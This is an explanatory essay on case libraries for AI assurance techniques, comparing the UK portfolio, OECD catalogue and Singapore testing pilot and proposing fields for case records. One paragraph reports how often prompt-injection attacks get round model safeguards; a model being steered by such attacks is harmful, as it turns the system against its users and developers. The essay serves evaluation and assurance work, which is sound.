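# Case libraries of AI safety and assurance techniques: recording what worked and what failed

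## What a case library is and what gap it fills

A case library of AI assurance techniques is a searchable collection of written case records. Each record describes one use of one technique to test an AI system, audit it or make it safer, and gives the result. The records are meant to help people choose a method by how it has performed, so a record of a method that failed can be as useful as a record of one that worked.

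AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets stated criteria. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines measuring as gathering data on how a system functions, evaluating as assessing its risks and effects (against an agreed benchmark, where one exists), and communicating as sharing the results in anything from an internal report to, eventually, a certificate. A technique is any method for testing or auditing a system or reducing the risk from it. Examples include bias audits, impact assessments, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to see how it misbehaves) and interpretability methods, which look inside a model for the causes of its behaviour.

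*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from assurance differently. It reserves "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for an examination that also covers how an organisation built the system. Under either usage, an audit is one technique among several.

### Choosing a check for a recruitment model

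The UK government illustrates the bias audit with the example of a growing company that has trained a model to sift job applicants and wants to know whether it treats some of them unfairly. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access, and measures which candidates the model lets through. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area, which matters because home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then helps the developers correct the model.

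In the illustration, the company has already made the difficult decision of which technique to use, and has settled on a third-party bias audit. It could have completed an impact assessment or had its own data scientists run an open-source fairness toolkit. To choose between these on the evidence, the company would need to know which problems each technique had revealed in comparable sifting models, which it had missed, and whether the resulting fixes worked. It would look for those answers in a case library.

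Other collections already exist and are easy to mistake for a case library. A tool catalogue lists the techniques that are available. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a catalogue of tools and metrics, which it presents on its *AI Risk & Accountability* pages. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT, 2025) is another kind of collection, compiling 831 mitigations from 13 documents that propose measures for organisations to take. Because these are proposals rather than results, the company could read all 831 without learning whether any had worked for anybody.

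An incident database records harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. The OECD runs one of these too, its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. People look up incidents by system and harm, so a reader has no direct way to find every case in which a bias audit came before the harm. A benchmark leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed test. Its users compare the models without questioning the test, whereas users of a case library want to know how good the test is.

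### When a technique has worked

A case counts as a success if the technique worked, even if the system did badly. The audit that exposed the preference for one area succeeded because it found a problem with the model. If the auditor had missed the problem and issued a clean report, the technique would have failed, even though the company would have been pleased.

| | Flaw reported | No flaw reported |
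|---|---|---|
| **Flaw present** | Hit: the technique worked and the system needs repair | Miss: the technique failed and the system may go into use with its flaw |
| **Flaw absent** | False alarm: the technique failed and the developers may repair something that was sound | Correct all-clear: the technique worked and the system is free of this flaw |

An audit report on its own fixes only the column. To find the row, somebody needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the flaw is there. A clean report without ground truth could be a correct all-clear or a miss, and nothing in the report distinguishes them. (Rates of misses and false alarms come from counting these cells over many cases, so an error about the row carries through to the rates.)

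Two auditors can also put the same model in different rows if they use different criteria. The UK government notes that before an audit can show that a system is safe to deploy, someone has to decide what "bias" and "fairness" mean in the context and whether some bias is acceptable.

The table fits techniques that look for flaws. For a technique meant to change something, such as a protocol for documenting training data, there may be no flaw to report, so its effectiveness has to be judged in a broader sense. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) defines effectiveness as the extent to which using a tool in a given context causes the desired outcome. It distinguishes effectiveness from usability, which is how easily a particular group can use the tool, and from efficacy, which is whether the tool can produce the outcome under ideal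 experimental conditions.

In their data-documentation example, the hope is that if the makers of a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and practitioners read that record before using the data, people will train models only on data that suits the task. A laboratory session in which volunteers fill in the form without trouble provides evidence about the recording step, but almost none about whether misuse of data has fallen.

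### How rarely anyone measures effectiveness

*Industry temperature check* (2022) provides early evidence of a gap. It was published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that ran an AI assurance programme. CDEI held roundtables, a symposium and interviews, and surveyed firms in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles. It found that many organisations in finance did not know which assurance techniques exist, where to look for them or which to use on a particular system. In the vehicle sector, it found little understanding of how to find, use and combine techniques.

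The survey had only 41 respondents, and its rankings were more mixed than the headline suggests. CDEI asked people to pick the three most pressing barriers in their sector. Lack of knowledge or skills was a high priority in all three sectors. Lack of awareness of the available techniques was high in finance, medium in recruitment and low in vehicles, and difficulty in choosing an appropriate technique or standard was no more than medium in any sector. Difficulty in choosing probably ranked no higher because people who do not yet know the options have not reached the point of finding the choice hard, though it may also be that choosing was not much of a problem. Either way, the survey supports a catalogue more strongly than a case library, although participants also asked for examples of "what does good look like?", and CDEI promised a portfolio of case studies in reply.

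A firm that has a list of techniques still has to find out which of them work. Berman and colleagues examined what the public record offered on this for responsible-AI tools, a broad class that includes software toolkits, workshop guides and documentation templates for dealing with ethical issues in AI development. Between October and December 2022, they compiled a list of 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computing research. They excluded 98, including high-level principles and bare fairness formulas that practitioners could not use directly. From the remaining 145 they selected 27 that varied in type, maker and stage of development, and analysed the 37 accompanying publications.

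Most of the evaluations in those publications were about usability. The methods were largely qualitative, with many workshops, worked examples and follow-up surveys. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness, and only to a limited extent. Two reported on the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other over a series of pilot workshops. A third credited a guide's societal impact to its effectiveness as an aid to ethical discussion, and the fourth noted that user-focused metrics capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

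The test conditions were a further weakness. Evaluators often described their set-ups as "realistic" or "real world", but Berman and colleagues found that participants tended to work alone on familiar public datasets, such as the COMPAS recidivism data or an extract from the 1994 US census. Evaluators frequently recruited participants through their own networks, and in some studies all the participants came from the large technology firm where the evaluators worked. A practitioner may find a fairness toolkit easy to use in such a session but later fail to get their team to act on its results. Ease of use can even work against a tool's purpose if it leads people to rely on the tool and trust it too much.

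Four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field, because Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth, searched only in English and read only public documents. Firms may hold better evaluations that they have never released, but an outsider choosing a tool cannot use those. Berman and colleagues also knew of no central repository for evaluations of these tools. They pointed to the What Works Clearinghouse as one model. The US Department of Education created it to collect evaluations of teaching programmes and judge how sound they are.

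More recent work suggests that the gap remains. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 220 tools and checked whether anyone had validated each one in any way, for example through a case study, an experiment or a pilot. It found that about two-thirds showed not even suggestive evidence of usability or effectiveness. Evidence of usability alone kept a tool out of that group, so at most about a third had evidence of effectiveness, and probably a good deal fewer. The figure covers only evidence in the tools' own materials, so it could leave out evaluations published elsewhere. The paper also shares several authors with the earlier one, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

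Kim and colleagues also illustrate why the gap is hard to close. Their assurance framework combines interviews, a grading matrix and a report template, and evidence of usability and effectiveness was one of their five requirements for it. They tried the framework on a document-tagging tool in a private firm (four interviewees) and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency (seven), and asked six experts for their opinion after a ten-minute presentation. The firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, so they could not test whether the framework's recommendations would have improved it. They write that testing effectiveness properly would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time and compares the framework with other approaches or existing practice. They judged such a multi-year study to be out of scope and called their findings initial evidence, which seems right.

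Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of general-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. They write that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, partly because models change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions. They cite the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of voluntary submissions from 20 organisations under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. By their account, most of the 20 combine metrics with expert judgement, but few disclose their full methods or systematically check whether the controls they document correspond to real-world outcomes. The submissions are self-reported, and the organisations range from multinationals to small research and educational institutions. In its summary of the findings,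 *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD acknowledges that this variety sometimes limits comparison between the reports.

Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documentation. Without one, nobody routinely goes back after an incident to record that an earlier check missed the problem.

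Prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs meant to get round its safeguards, is an exception because developers do publish figures on it. Bengio and colleagues report that, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate of these attacks fell, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. These figures measure how often safeguards fail, although the developers reported them themselves. Failure is easier to measure here because an attack plainly succeeds or does not, which few people would say of unfairness in a recruitment model.

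### Whether past cases carry over

The main doubt about case libraries is that techniques may perform so differently across settings that past cases are a poor guide to the next one. This doubt has considerable support. Berman and colleagues treat a tool's effectiveness as tied to its social context, and they warn that an apparent success may be due more to pressure from management, keen participants or a workplace culture that emphasises ethics than to the tool. An audit that worked because the auditor had full access and a director who wanted the answer may achieve nothing in a firm with neither. Past results may also become outdated, because many of these tools are software that changes from version to version, and the systems people use them on change too.

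Berman and colleagues offer a partial answer. They say evaluators should describe the setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether it resembles their own. They also suggest recording factors that might explain a result but can't be controlled for, and studying them as possible signs of when a tool will work. A library could then investigate the differences between settings, but it would need many records of the same technique in different places. So few evaluations of effectiveness are public that nobody can yet say how much performance varies. Until such records exist, failures may be more useful to record than successes. A success at one firm with a helpful director establishes much less than a well-documented miss, which is enough to refute the claim that a technique always catches a certain flaw.

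## What the existing collections contain

Three public collections come closest to a case library: the UK government's portfolio of assurance case studies, the OECD's catalogue of tools, and the case studies from a testing pilot in Singapore. Each has a place where a contributor could report that a technique failed. They differ in who writes the entries, what the organisers check, and how much a reader can learn about any one use of a technique.

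### The UK portfolio

CDEI, the government body behind the industry survey described earlier, developed the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques with techUK, a trade association for technology firms. CDEI's launch announcement, *From principles to practice* (7 June 2023), presents the portfolio as a way to address the lack of knowledge found by the survey by showing the range of options. CDEI invited organisations in every sector to send in case studies, and warned that including one did not mean the government endorsed the technique or the organisation.

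The guidance page, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the portfolio. It lists eight types of technique:

- Impact assessment tries to anticipate a system's effects.
- Impact evaluation looks back at those effects once the system is in use.
- A bias audit examines inputs and outputs for unfairness.
- A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own policies or the law.
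- Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, organisation or person has met a standard.
- Conformity assessment checks, before a product reaches the market, that it meets the specifications claimed for it.
- Performance testing measures a system against set quantitative requirements.
- Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement.

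The portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, has eleven types, because it adds data assurance, risk assessment and assurance warranties. Visitors can filter the case studies by kind of AI, sector, regulatory principle, business function, technique, and whether the approach is technical, procedural or educational. The company with the recruitment model could select "Human Resources" and "Bias Audit", but it could not pick out the audits that had missed something, because there is no filter for results.

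The latest count of the portfolio is 72 use cases, from Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques*, an undated note for the law firm Burges Salmon. The government still maintains the search page and last published a change to it on 9 April 2026. That change may have been only a new line of text, so it is not evidence that anyone has added case studies recently.

### The early submission form

Before the launch, techUK gathered case studies through a 17-question online form, *AI Assurance case studies*. After the submitter's email address, techUK asked for the organisation, its sector, the category of technique, the functions of the AI system, a description of the technique in up to 200 words, the reason for choosing it and the regulatory principle it served. It then asked about the stage of the system's life, who carried out the technique, who would receive the output, and any other techniques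 or business processes involved. The last two questions covered benefits and limitations, with up to 200 words for each.

No question directly covered what the technique had found or what happened afterwards. The closest question was about who "will be informed and/or act upon the output". A submitter could answer that fully on the day an audit ended, and readers would still not know whether the developers had changed the model or whether a flaw the auditor missed had been discovered six months later.

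The hints beside the question on limitations probably steered people away from reporting failures too. techUK gave two examples: poor access to reliable information about the system, and a lack of clear thresholds to evaluate it against. Both are obstacles to carrying out an audit, so someone who took them as a guide would describe similar obstacles and leave out errors in the audit's result, such as misses and false alarms.

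CDEI planned to sift the responses and check their quality based on their relevance to AI assurance, to trustworthiness, and to the government's proposed principles for regulation. A relevant entry that exaggerated its success could pass such a check. However, techUK reserved the option of putting submitters in touch with CDEI to expand on a case, so officials had a chance to ask further questions.

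The form's question about limitations began "Within this case study", which directs the submitter to a particular use, but the published entries usually have the heading "Limitations of the approach", which invites remarks about the method in general.

### Seven published entries

The entries do tend to contain general remarks. Of seven portfolio entries found by searching, none reports a failure that somebody observed in the use it describes. Six name general drawbacks and one discusses uncertainty about a law. The sample is small and not random. Even with a random sample of seven, if a quarter of the 72 entries reported failures, a reader would find none about one time in eight. Reports of failure are therefore probably not the norm, but the portfolio may still contain some.

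Most of the drawbacks concern effort and access. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes a template that suppliers and government customers fill in with evidence about a system. It states that the work needs a range of expertise and plenty of staff time, and that suppliers may withhold information. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes an open-source tool for setting out the argument that a system meets an ethical goal, and also lists time and organisational capacity as limitations. Advai says its dashboard for managers may not fully replace technical experts and depends on the quality of its connections to the customer's models.

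Aival sells software that lets buyers compare medical-imaging products on their own data. It notes that the data should be representative and that vendors must be willing to take part. It adds one favourable remark from experience, that vendors usually agree if the customer asks. Similarly, Holistic AI writes in *Audits* that limited access to a system could make an audit shallower, but that its auditors extract as much information as they can.

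The recruitment company would probably turn first to Holistic AI's *NYC Bias Audits*. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of hiring tools, and this entry describes a platform for conducting them. The platform compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, including combinations of the two. The entry's section on limitations covers only who falls within the law's scope and how the city will enforce it. The company would learn what an audit calculates and what the client receives, but not how often an audit misses a biased model.

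Only one of the seven, OECD's *Resaro’s Performance and Robustness Evaluation* (2024), follows a technique through a particular job. It is the OECD catalogue's version of the portfolio entry. Resaro, a testing firm, compared several vendors' facial recognition systems, which had to run on small devices in the field. It built its own test data to simulate the buyer's conditions and looked for the causes of the systems' missed detections and false alarms. The entry doesn't say how often Resaro's own test might pass a bad system. It includes only a general caution that a test is a snapshot and may not cover every real situation.

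Even so, this entry gives buyers in a similar position two concrete reasons to doubt a good benchmark score. Resaro explains why a well-known public benchmark, run by the US standards institute NIST, did not suit the job. Standard benchmarks assume powerful servers, and some vendors do not sell the algorithm they entered for the NIST test.

The other six entries describe a product or method in general, so they are more like tool catalogue entries than case records. Some may have evidence behind them. The entry on the Turing and York tool, for instance, links to a report on its validation in digital mental healthcare. But each of the seven entries came from the developer of the technique it describes, who has an obvious reason not to dwell on misses.

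### The OECD catalogue

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* covers almost anything that might make AI more trustworthy, from software to staff workshops and technical standards, and has accounts of use attached. Toolmakers and third parties can submit tools. The OECD also automatically imports projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, if they rank in roughly the top tenth by how many people have copied or bookmarked them. ChatGPT fills in some of the classification fields, and the OECD arranges a later review. Popularity is a reasonable sign that programmers find a project interesting, but it doesn't show that the project works well.

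The OECD says its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but states in a disclaimer on the same page that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools. It probably means that staff check whether an entry describes a tool fairly but do not test whether the tool works, so readers should not treat a listing as a mark of quality.

The OECD catalogue's update policy also works against keeping a record of failure. The OECD regularly reviews the catalogue, encourages organisations to update their entries, and removes any initiative that has gone two years without an update. This makes sense for a catalogue of available tools, but it would harm a case library, because a tool that its makers abandoned after poor results would be among the first removed.

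Users of a tool can submit a use case, which the OECD links to the tool's entry. Resaro's use case has separate headings for the benefits and the shortcomings of using the tool "in this use case". That wording refers to a particular event more clearly than the UK heading does, but Resaro still listed general drawbacks.

One page of the OECD's list shows 20 use cases with one-line summaries, none of which mentions a tool that failed. In one, FairLens detected racial bias in an algorithm that predicts reoffending. In another, Google's What-If tool helped a developer spot errors in a health care model. The use case on human resource management is not a real use but a "sample scenario" that illustrates how a tool works. The full entries may be more balanced, since a one-line summary leaves little room to describe failures.

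### Three criticised methods in the catalogue

A catalogue that does not test its tools can help spread a method to settings where it does not make sense. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, looked for signs of this in 18 governance tools, mostly from governments and intergovernmental bodies. It counted the whole OECD catalogue as one tool. It searched for three methods that researchers have criticised: the four-fifths rule, which tests for unfair selection, and SHAP and LIME, which are used to explain a model's decisions.

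The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. An employer calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of applicants selected by the number who applied. If a group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a model that sifts applications passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's (0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7), which is below the threshold.

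The rule was always a rough guide. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not. In 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" for the start of an investigation and cautioned against relying on it alone.

If a model passes 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8 and the model would meet the threshold. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 50% for men and 42% for women, the ratio is 0.84. The model meets the threshold, although chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap.

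A model can also look fair by sex and by race, but unfair when the two are combined. For example, suppose each of four groups has 100 applicants, and a model passes 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. Men and women both pass at a rate of 40%, as do Black and white applicants, so the ratio of pass rates is 1 for sex and 1 for race. Yet Black women pass at 0.6 times the rate of Black men. The literature calls this "fairness gerrymandering".

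Kaye and Dixon nonetheless found the 80% threshold coded into three open-source fairness tools, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing, and report that people apply the rule outside hiring and outside the United States. Users of these tools may not know where the threshold came from, and may treat a pass as proof of fairness when its original users would have treated it as one piece of evidence. Holistic AI's use of the threshold is easier to defend because its audits concern hiring in New York, cover combined groups, and use the threshold to inform recommendations for the employer or vendor.

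SHAP adapts a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to measure each player's contribution to a joint total. A player's contribution is the average amount the total rises when that player joins the game, taken over every order in which the players could join. SHAP treats a model's input features as the players and its output for one case as the total.

For example, suppose a sifting model gives a typical applicant 40 points. One applicant's experience alone would raise her score to 60, her postcode alone would raise it to 50, and the two together raise it to 80. Experience adds 20 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, so its SHAP value is the average, 25. The postcode adds 10 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 40, the difference between her score and the typical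 score.

The postcode's value of 15 is easy to misread because it is an average. Leaving the postcode out would lower her score by 20 points, from 80 to 60, because the postcode matters more for someone with her experience. The values also depend on which features the modeller counts as players. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools. Many could not accurately describe what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

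LIME also explains one decision at a time. It samples randomly around the case to see how the model responds, then fits a simpler, linear model to the responses. The linear model may be a good guide only close to that case. Because the sampling is random, a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation. Researchers have also found that people can manipulate LIME's explanations.

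Kaye and Dixon use the term "off-label", borrowed from medicine, for methods that people apply outside their intended scope. The term fits the four-fifths rule better than it fits SHAP and LIME, which are meant for explaining models. With those two, people may instead expect too much of an explanation. Explaining why a model rejected one applicant is not the same as auditing the model, and a model with a low SHAP value for ethnicity could still be using postcodes as a substitute for it.

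### What the 2023 review found

Kaye and Dixon found that seven of the 18 tools (about 39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three methods. Some coverage overstated the problem. In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Andrews reported that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws".

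The seven range from AI Verify, the Singapore government's testing software with a built-in SHAP component, to Chile's standard terms for public purchasing of AI, which mention LIME as a possible explanation tool. An accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office counts because it gives AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that an organisation might consider. The Monetary Authority of Singapore also counts, although one of its documents warned that SHAP, LIME and similar techniques "may themselves introduce bias". The 39% measures how widely the methods had spread, not the share of tools that had given somebody a wrong answer.

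The detailed list for the OECD catalogue has 15 entries. Three are the fairness tools and the other 12 involve SHAP, LIME or related methods, which probably explains why the report's main findings give the number as "at least 12". A listing does not prove misuse. SHAP can give useful insight into a model, as some of the scholars who warn about it acknowledge. Someone choosing a tool also needs a record of the kinds of model on which SHAP's explanations have proved misleading, and of how anyone found out. Kaye and Dixon's suggested template for catalogues would partly meet this need, with fields for the context of use, evidence that the tool is valid and reliable, and conflicts of interest.

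The OECD accepted much of the criticism. In Andrews's article, Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, said that the organisation was aware of the concerns and agreed with them. She said that it could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed, but that it was working on a way for people to notify it of problems. (Dixon had helped to create the catalogue, so the criticism came partly from within.)

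A channel for short notices of problems could matter more than another round of vetting. Users can already submit a critical use case, but few are likely to write a full account of a tool that didn't work for them. A short notice would take much less effort. The OECD says it compiles and updates the catalogue through submissions, automated imports and regular reviews, but does not mention a channel for such notices.

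### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They arranged the tests themselves, pairing organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the main report on the pilot, sets out five ground rules. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text). It had to be live or on its way to going live, which ruled out proofs of concept. The testing had to be technical, not a review of procedures. It had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying model, and the testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application.

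These rules address several weaknesses that Berman and colleagues found in evaluations of responsible-AI tools, such as reliance on familiar public datasets and on participants from the evaluators' own networks. They also guarantee that each case concerns a particular application, which six of the seven UK entries do not. However, outside testers are independent only of the application, not of their own methods, because testing firms have services to sell. One of the pilot's aims was to lay the foundations for a viable market in assurance.

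The pilot produced 17 case studies, one of which resembles the recruitment company's situation. AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up whose tool helps employers screen and evaluate job candidates. Fairly AI, a firm that provides software and services for managing AI risk, tested the tool for bias using synthetic candidate profiles that varied by sex, by race, and by both.

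This design isolates the effect of demographics better than comparing real applicants, who also differ in experience and qualifications. If two synthetic profiles are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in their scores must come from the demographic details. Varying sex and race together also helps to catch bias that testers would miss if they looked at each separately.

The case summary also states that the pilot did not cover the step in which Mind Interview's application converts video or audio into text. Because the test began with written profiles, it would not reveal whether the conversion worked less well for some accents. Readers can therefore tell where a clean result would stop applying, which is more useful than a general warning that no test covers everything.

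The summary also has a section headed "Challenges and Insights", where a tester could report that a method had failed. But the heading is broad enough to cover any lesson, including problems as different as trouble obtaining data and a bias test that missed bias. Finding out whether Fairly AI's test had missed anything would require ground truth, which the pilot was not set up to supply. The AI Verify Foundation's stated aims included building a market, informing future testing standards and guiding the development of testing software, but not measuring how often the testers were wrong.

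The table compares the three collections on the points that matter most to someone choosing a technique.

| | UK portfolio | OECD catalogue | Singapore pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the entries** | Organisations that submit them; the technique's developer in all seven entries examined | Tool makers, users and other third parties, plus automated imports | Tests by outside firms, arranged by the organisers |
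| **Organisers' check** | Relevance to assurance and to the regulatory principles | Accuracy of submissions, but no vetting of the tools themselves | Ground rules on the application, the test and the tester |
| **Number of cases** | 72 at the last reported count | At least 20 use cases, in addition to the tools | 17 |
| **Use on a particular system** | One of the seven entries examined | Some of the use cases | Every case |
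| **Place where a failure could appear** | "Limitations of the approach" | "Shortcomings of using the tool in this use case" | "Challenges and Insights" |
| **What happened afterwards** | No question about it on the early form | No separate heading in the Resaro use case | Not among the pilot's stated aims |

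## What a case record should hold

A useful form can be shorter than techUK's, which had 17 questions but none about what the technique found. Ten fields are enough for a reader to judge how a technique performed and whether the case resembles their own.

The table below fills in the ten fields for an imaginary test of the bias audit. The recruitment company's developers make 20 copies of their sifting model and plant a preference for one postcode area in half of them. They then see which copies the auditor flags.

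| Field | Entry for the imaginary test | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim tested** | The audit detects a preference for applicants from one area | Whether the case concerns the reader's problem |
| **System and version** | Model for sifting job applications, release 2.3 | Whether the reader's system is similar enough |
| **Technique, version and settings** | Pass rates by postcode area, flagged below 80% of the highest | Whether the reader can run the same check |
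| **Access and effort** | Outputs only; two auditors for six days | Whether the reader can afford it |
| **Comparison method** | A free fairness toolkit on the same 20 copies, which found 6 of the 10 flaws | Whether something simpler would do |
| **Source of ground truth** | Flaws planted by the developers | How far to trust the result |
| **Result with its denominator** | 7 of 10 flaws found; 1 false alarm in 10 sound copies | How many misses and false alarms to expect |
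| **Who ran it and who paid** | An audit firm, paid by the company | How much to allow for bias |
| **What somebody decided** | The company runs the toolkit monthly and the audit yearly | Whether the result changes practice |
| **Date for review** | Next major release, or 12 months | Whether the record still applies |

The claim in the first row is about the audit rather than the model. The comparison row makes the auditor's result of seven flaws out of ten less impressive, because a free toolkit found six.

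Techniques, like systems, change between uses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions OpenAI rewrote as open-ended ones for its o3 report, to make the test harder and more realistic. Filing both sets of scores under "ProtocolQA" would mix results from two different tests.

### The experience factory

Software engineers have tried to solve a similar problem. In 1989 Victor Basili of the University of Maryland proposed the "experience factory", a separate group that works alongside an organisation's project teams, collects their data and lessons, analyses them across projects, and passes the results to the next team as models and advice. The group is separate because teams with deadlines rarely have time to write up their experience for others.

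The idea of an experience factory grew out of NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which recorded a 75% fall in development defect rates between its 1987 and 1991 baselines and a further 37% fall by 1995. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the experience factory.

Vegas and Basili (2005), in *A Characterization Schema for Software Testing Techniques*, applied the idea to choosing a testing technique. Testers had dozens of techniques available but kept reusing the few they knew. Vegas and Basili designed a form with 32 attributes, which a librarian would fill in once for each technique using information from researchers and testers.

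The first draft of the form came from textbooks, and was then revised through a survey of 16 people who developed or used testing techniques. About three-quarters of the attributes in the resulting version came only from practitioners, and none came only from researchers. Practitioners added details that the textbooks had left out and that would make up most of a case record, including the earlier projects that had used a technique, the tools and people involved, and what users thought of it afterwards.

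These additions were also hard to fill in. When Vegas and Basili completed the form for decision coverage, a technique that exercises the different outcomes of each decision in a program, they had to leave all three fields about earlier projects blank. They explain that companies dislike publishing such data, if they keep it at all. They also found that published sources sometimes contradicted each other on how effective a technique was. With one entry per technique, somebody has to choose a single value. Separate case records would keep each result next to the conditions that produced it, and those might explain the disagreement.

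For their main trial, Vegas and Basili recruited 87 final-year computing students in Madrid to choose testing techniques for software projects such as a car park control system. The students used either a paper catalogue of completed forms or three textbooks.

| Average per selection | Catalogue | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques considered | 13 | 8.3 |
| Techniques chosen | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Items of information used | 12.6 | 7.8 |
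| Items of information missed | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Students took less than half as long to study and select techniques with the catalogue as with the textbooks. The comparison was not quite fair, because the catalogue was in Spanish and the textbooks were in English, a language many of the students found difficult. The students also noticed more missing information when they used the catalogue, mainly because some of its fields were blank.

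The trial did not show whether the catalogue led to better choices, and Vegas and Basili write that they could not demonstrate its effectiveness. People who choose faster and from more options can still choose wrongly, so the case for structured records rests on evidence that they make choosing quicker and more systematic. In a later paper with Natalia Juristo, Vegas and Basili call such a form "only part of the solution".

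### Two formats for reporting AI evaluations

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the circumstances of an audit, with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, what access and resources they have, the integrity of the process (how the auditors were selected and paid), and review. Under each heading, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

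Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, for how fully they covered these points. Only seven specified the auditors' resources. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people who supplied human scores for comparison. None stated what changes would make the evaluation out of date. Case records compiled from these reports would therefore contain little about who paid and no date for review.

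STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is narrower and more exacting, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria cover the number of test items, the grading, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the scores and the human baseline. Outsiders can use them to check a company's report, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025.

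A case library should borrow two of STREAM's criteria for its "claim tested" field. The first is whether the report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. The second is whether it states what would falsify its conclusions, and whether the evaluators registered this in advance. If the recruitment company's auditor had recorded beforehand that finding fewer than eight of the ten flaws would count as failure, nobody could later present seven as a success.

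Both formats concern the quality of reporting. A report could do well on either even if the test it describes missed the danger it was meant to detect, so a case library also needs the fields for ground truth and for what happened next.

### Filling in a defeater card

A third format, from safety engineering, starts from the ways assurance can fail. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices often write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in that argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 documentation criteria from a review of 46 papers and turns them into a one-page card for each defeater.

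One of their examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The writer first gives the card a number, type, version, date and status. Under "What?", they name the claim at risk, that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards in the air. They then describe the defeater, which is that in some conditions the drone's sensors disagree and it switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. They also give the source, simulated trials confirmed by real flights.

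The writer explains under "Why?" how this undermines the argument. The engineers assumed that several sensors would back each other up, but when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify shared errors. "Why?" also covers severity. "Who?" lists the reviewers' expertise and any automated tools. "When?" covers the trigger (glare or partial cloud), the frequency and the stage of development. "Where?" gives the component and the operating conditions.

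Under "How?" the writer proposes stopping the camera from pointing too close to the sun. They also give the evidence for this remedy, its limitations (some drones cannot use it) and the remaining risk.

The finished card also shows why a record should explain where its denominators come from. It reports delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, sensor disagreement in 15% of 100 missions, and a check of the remedy over 50 flights. A reader cannot tell whether the eight flights were among the 100 missions, or how the planners chose the eight. Two in eight could be a typical rate or the result of choosing to test in difficult conditions.

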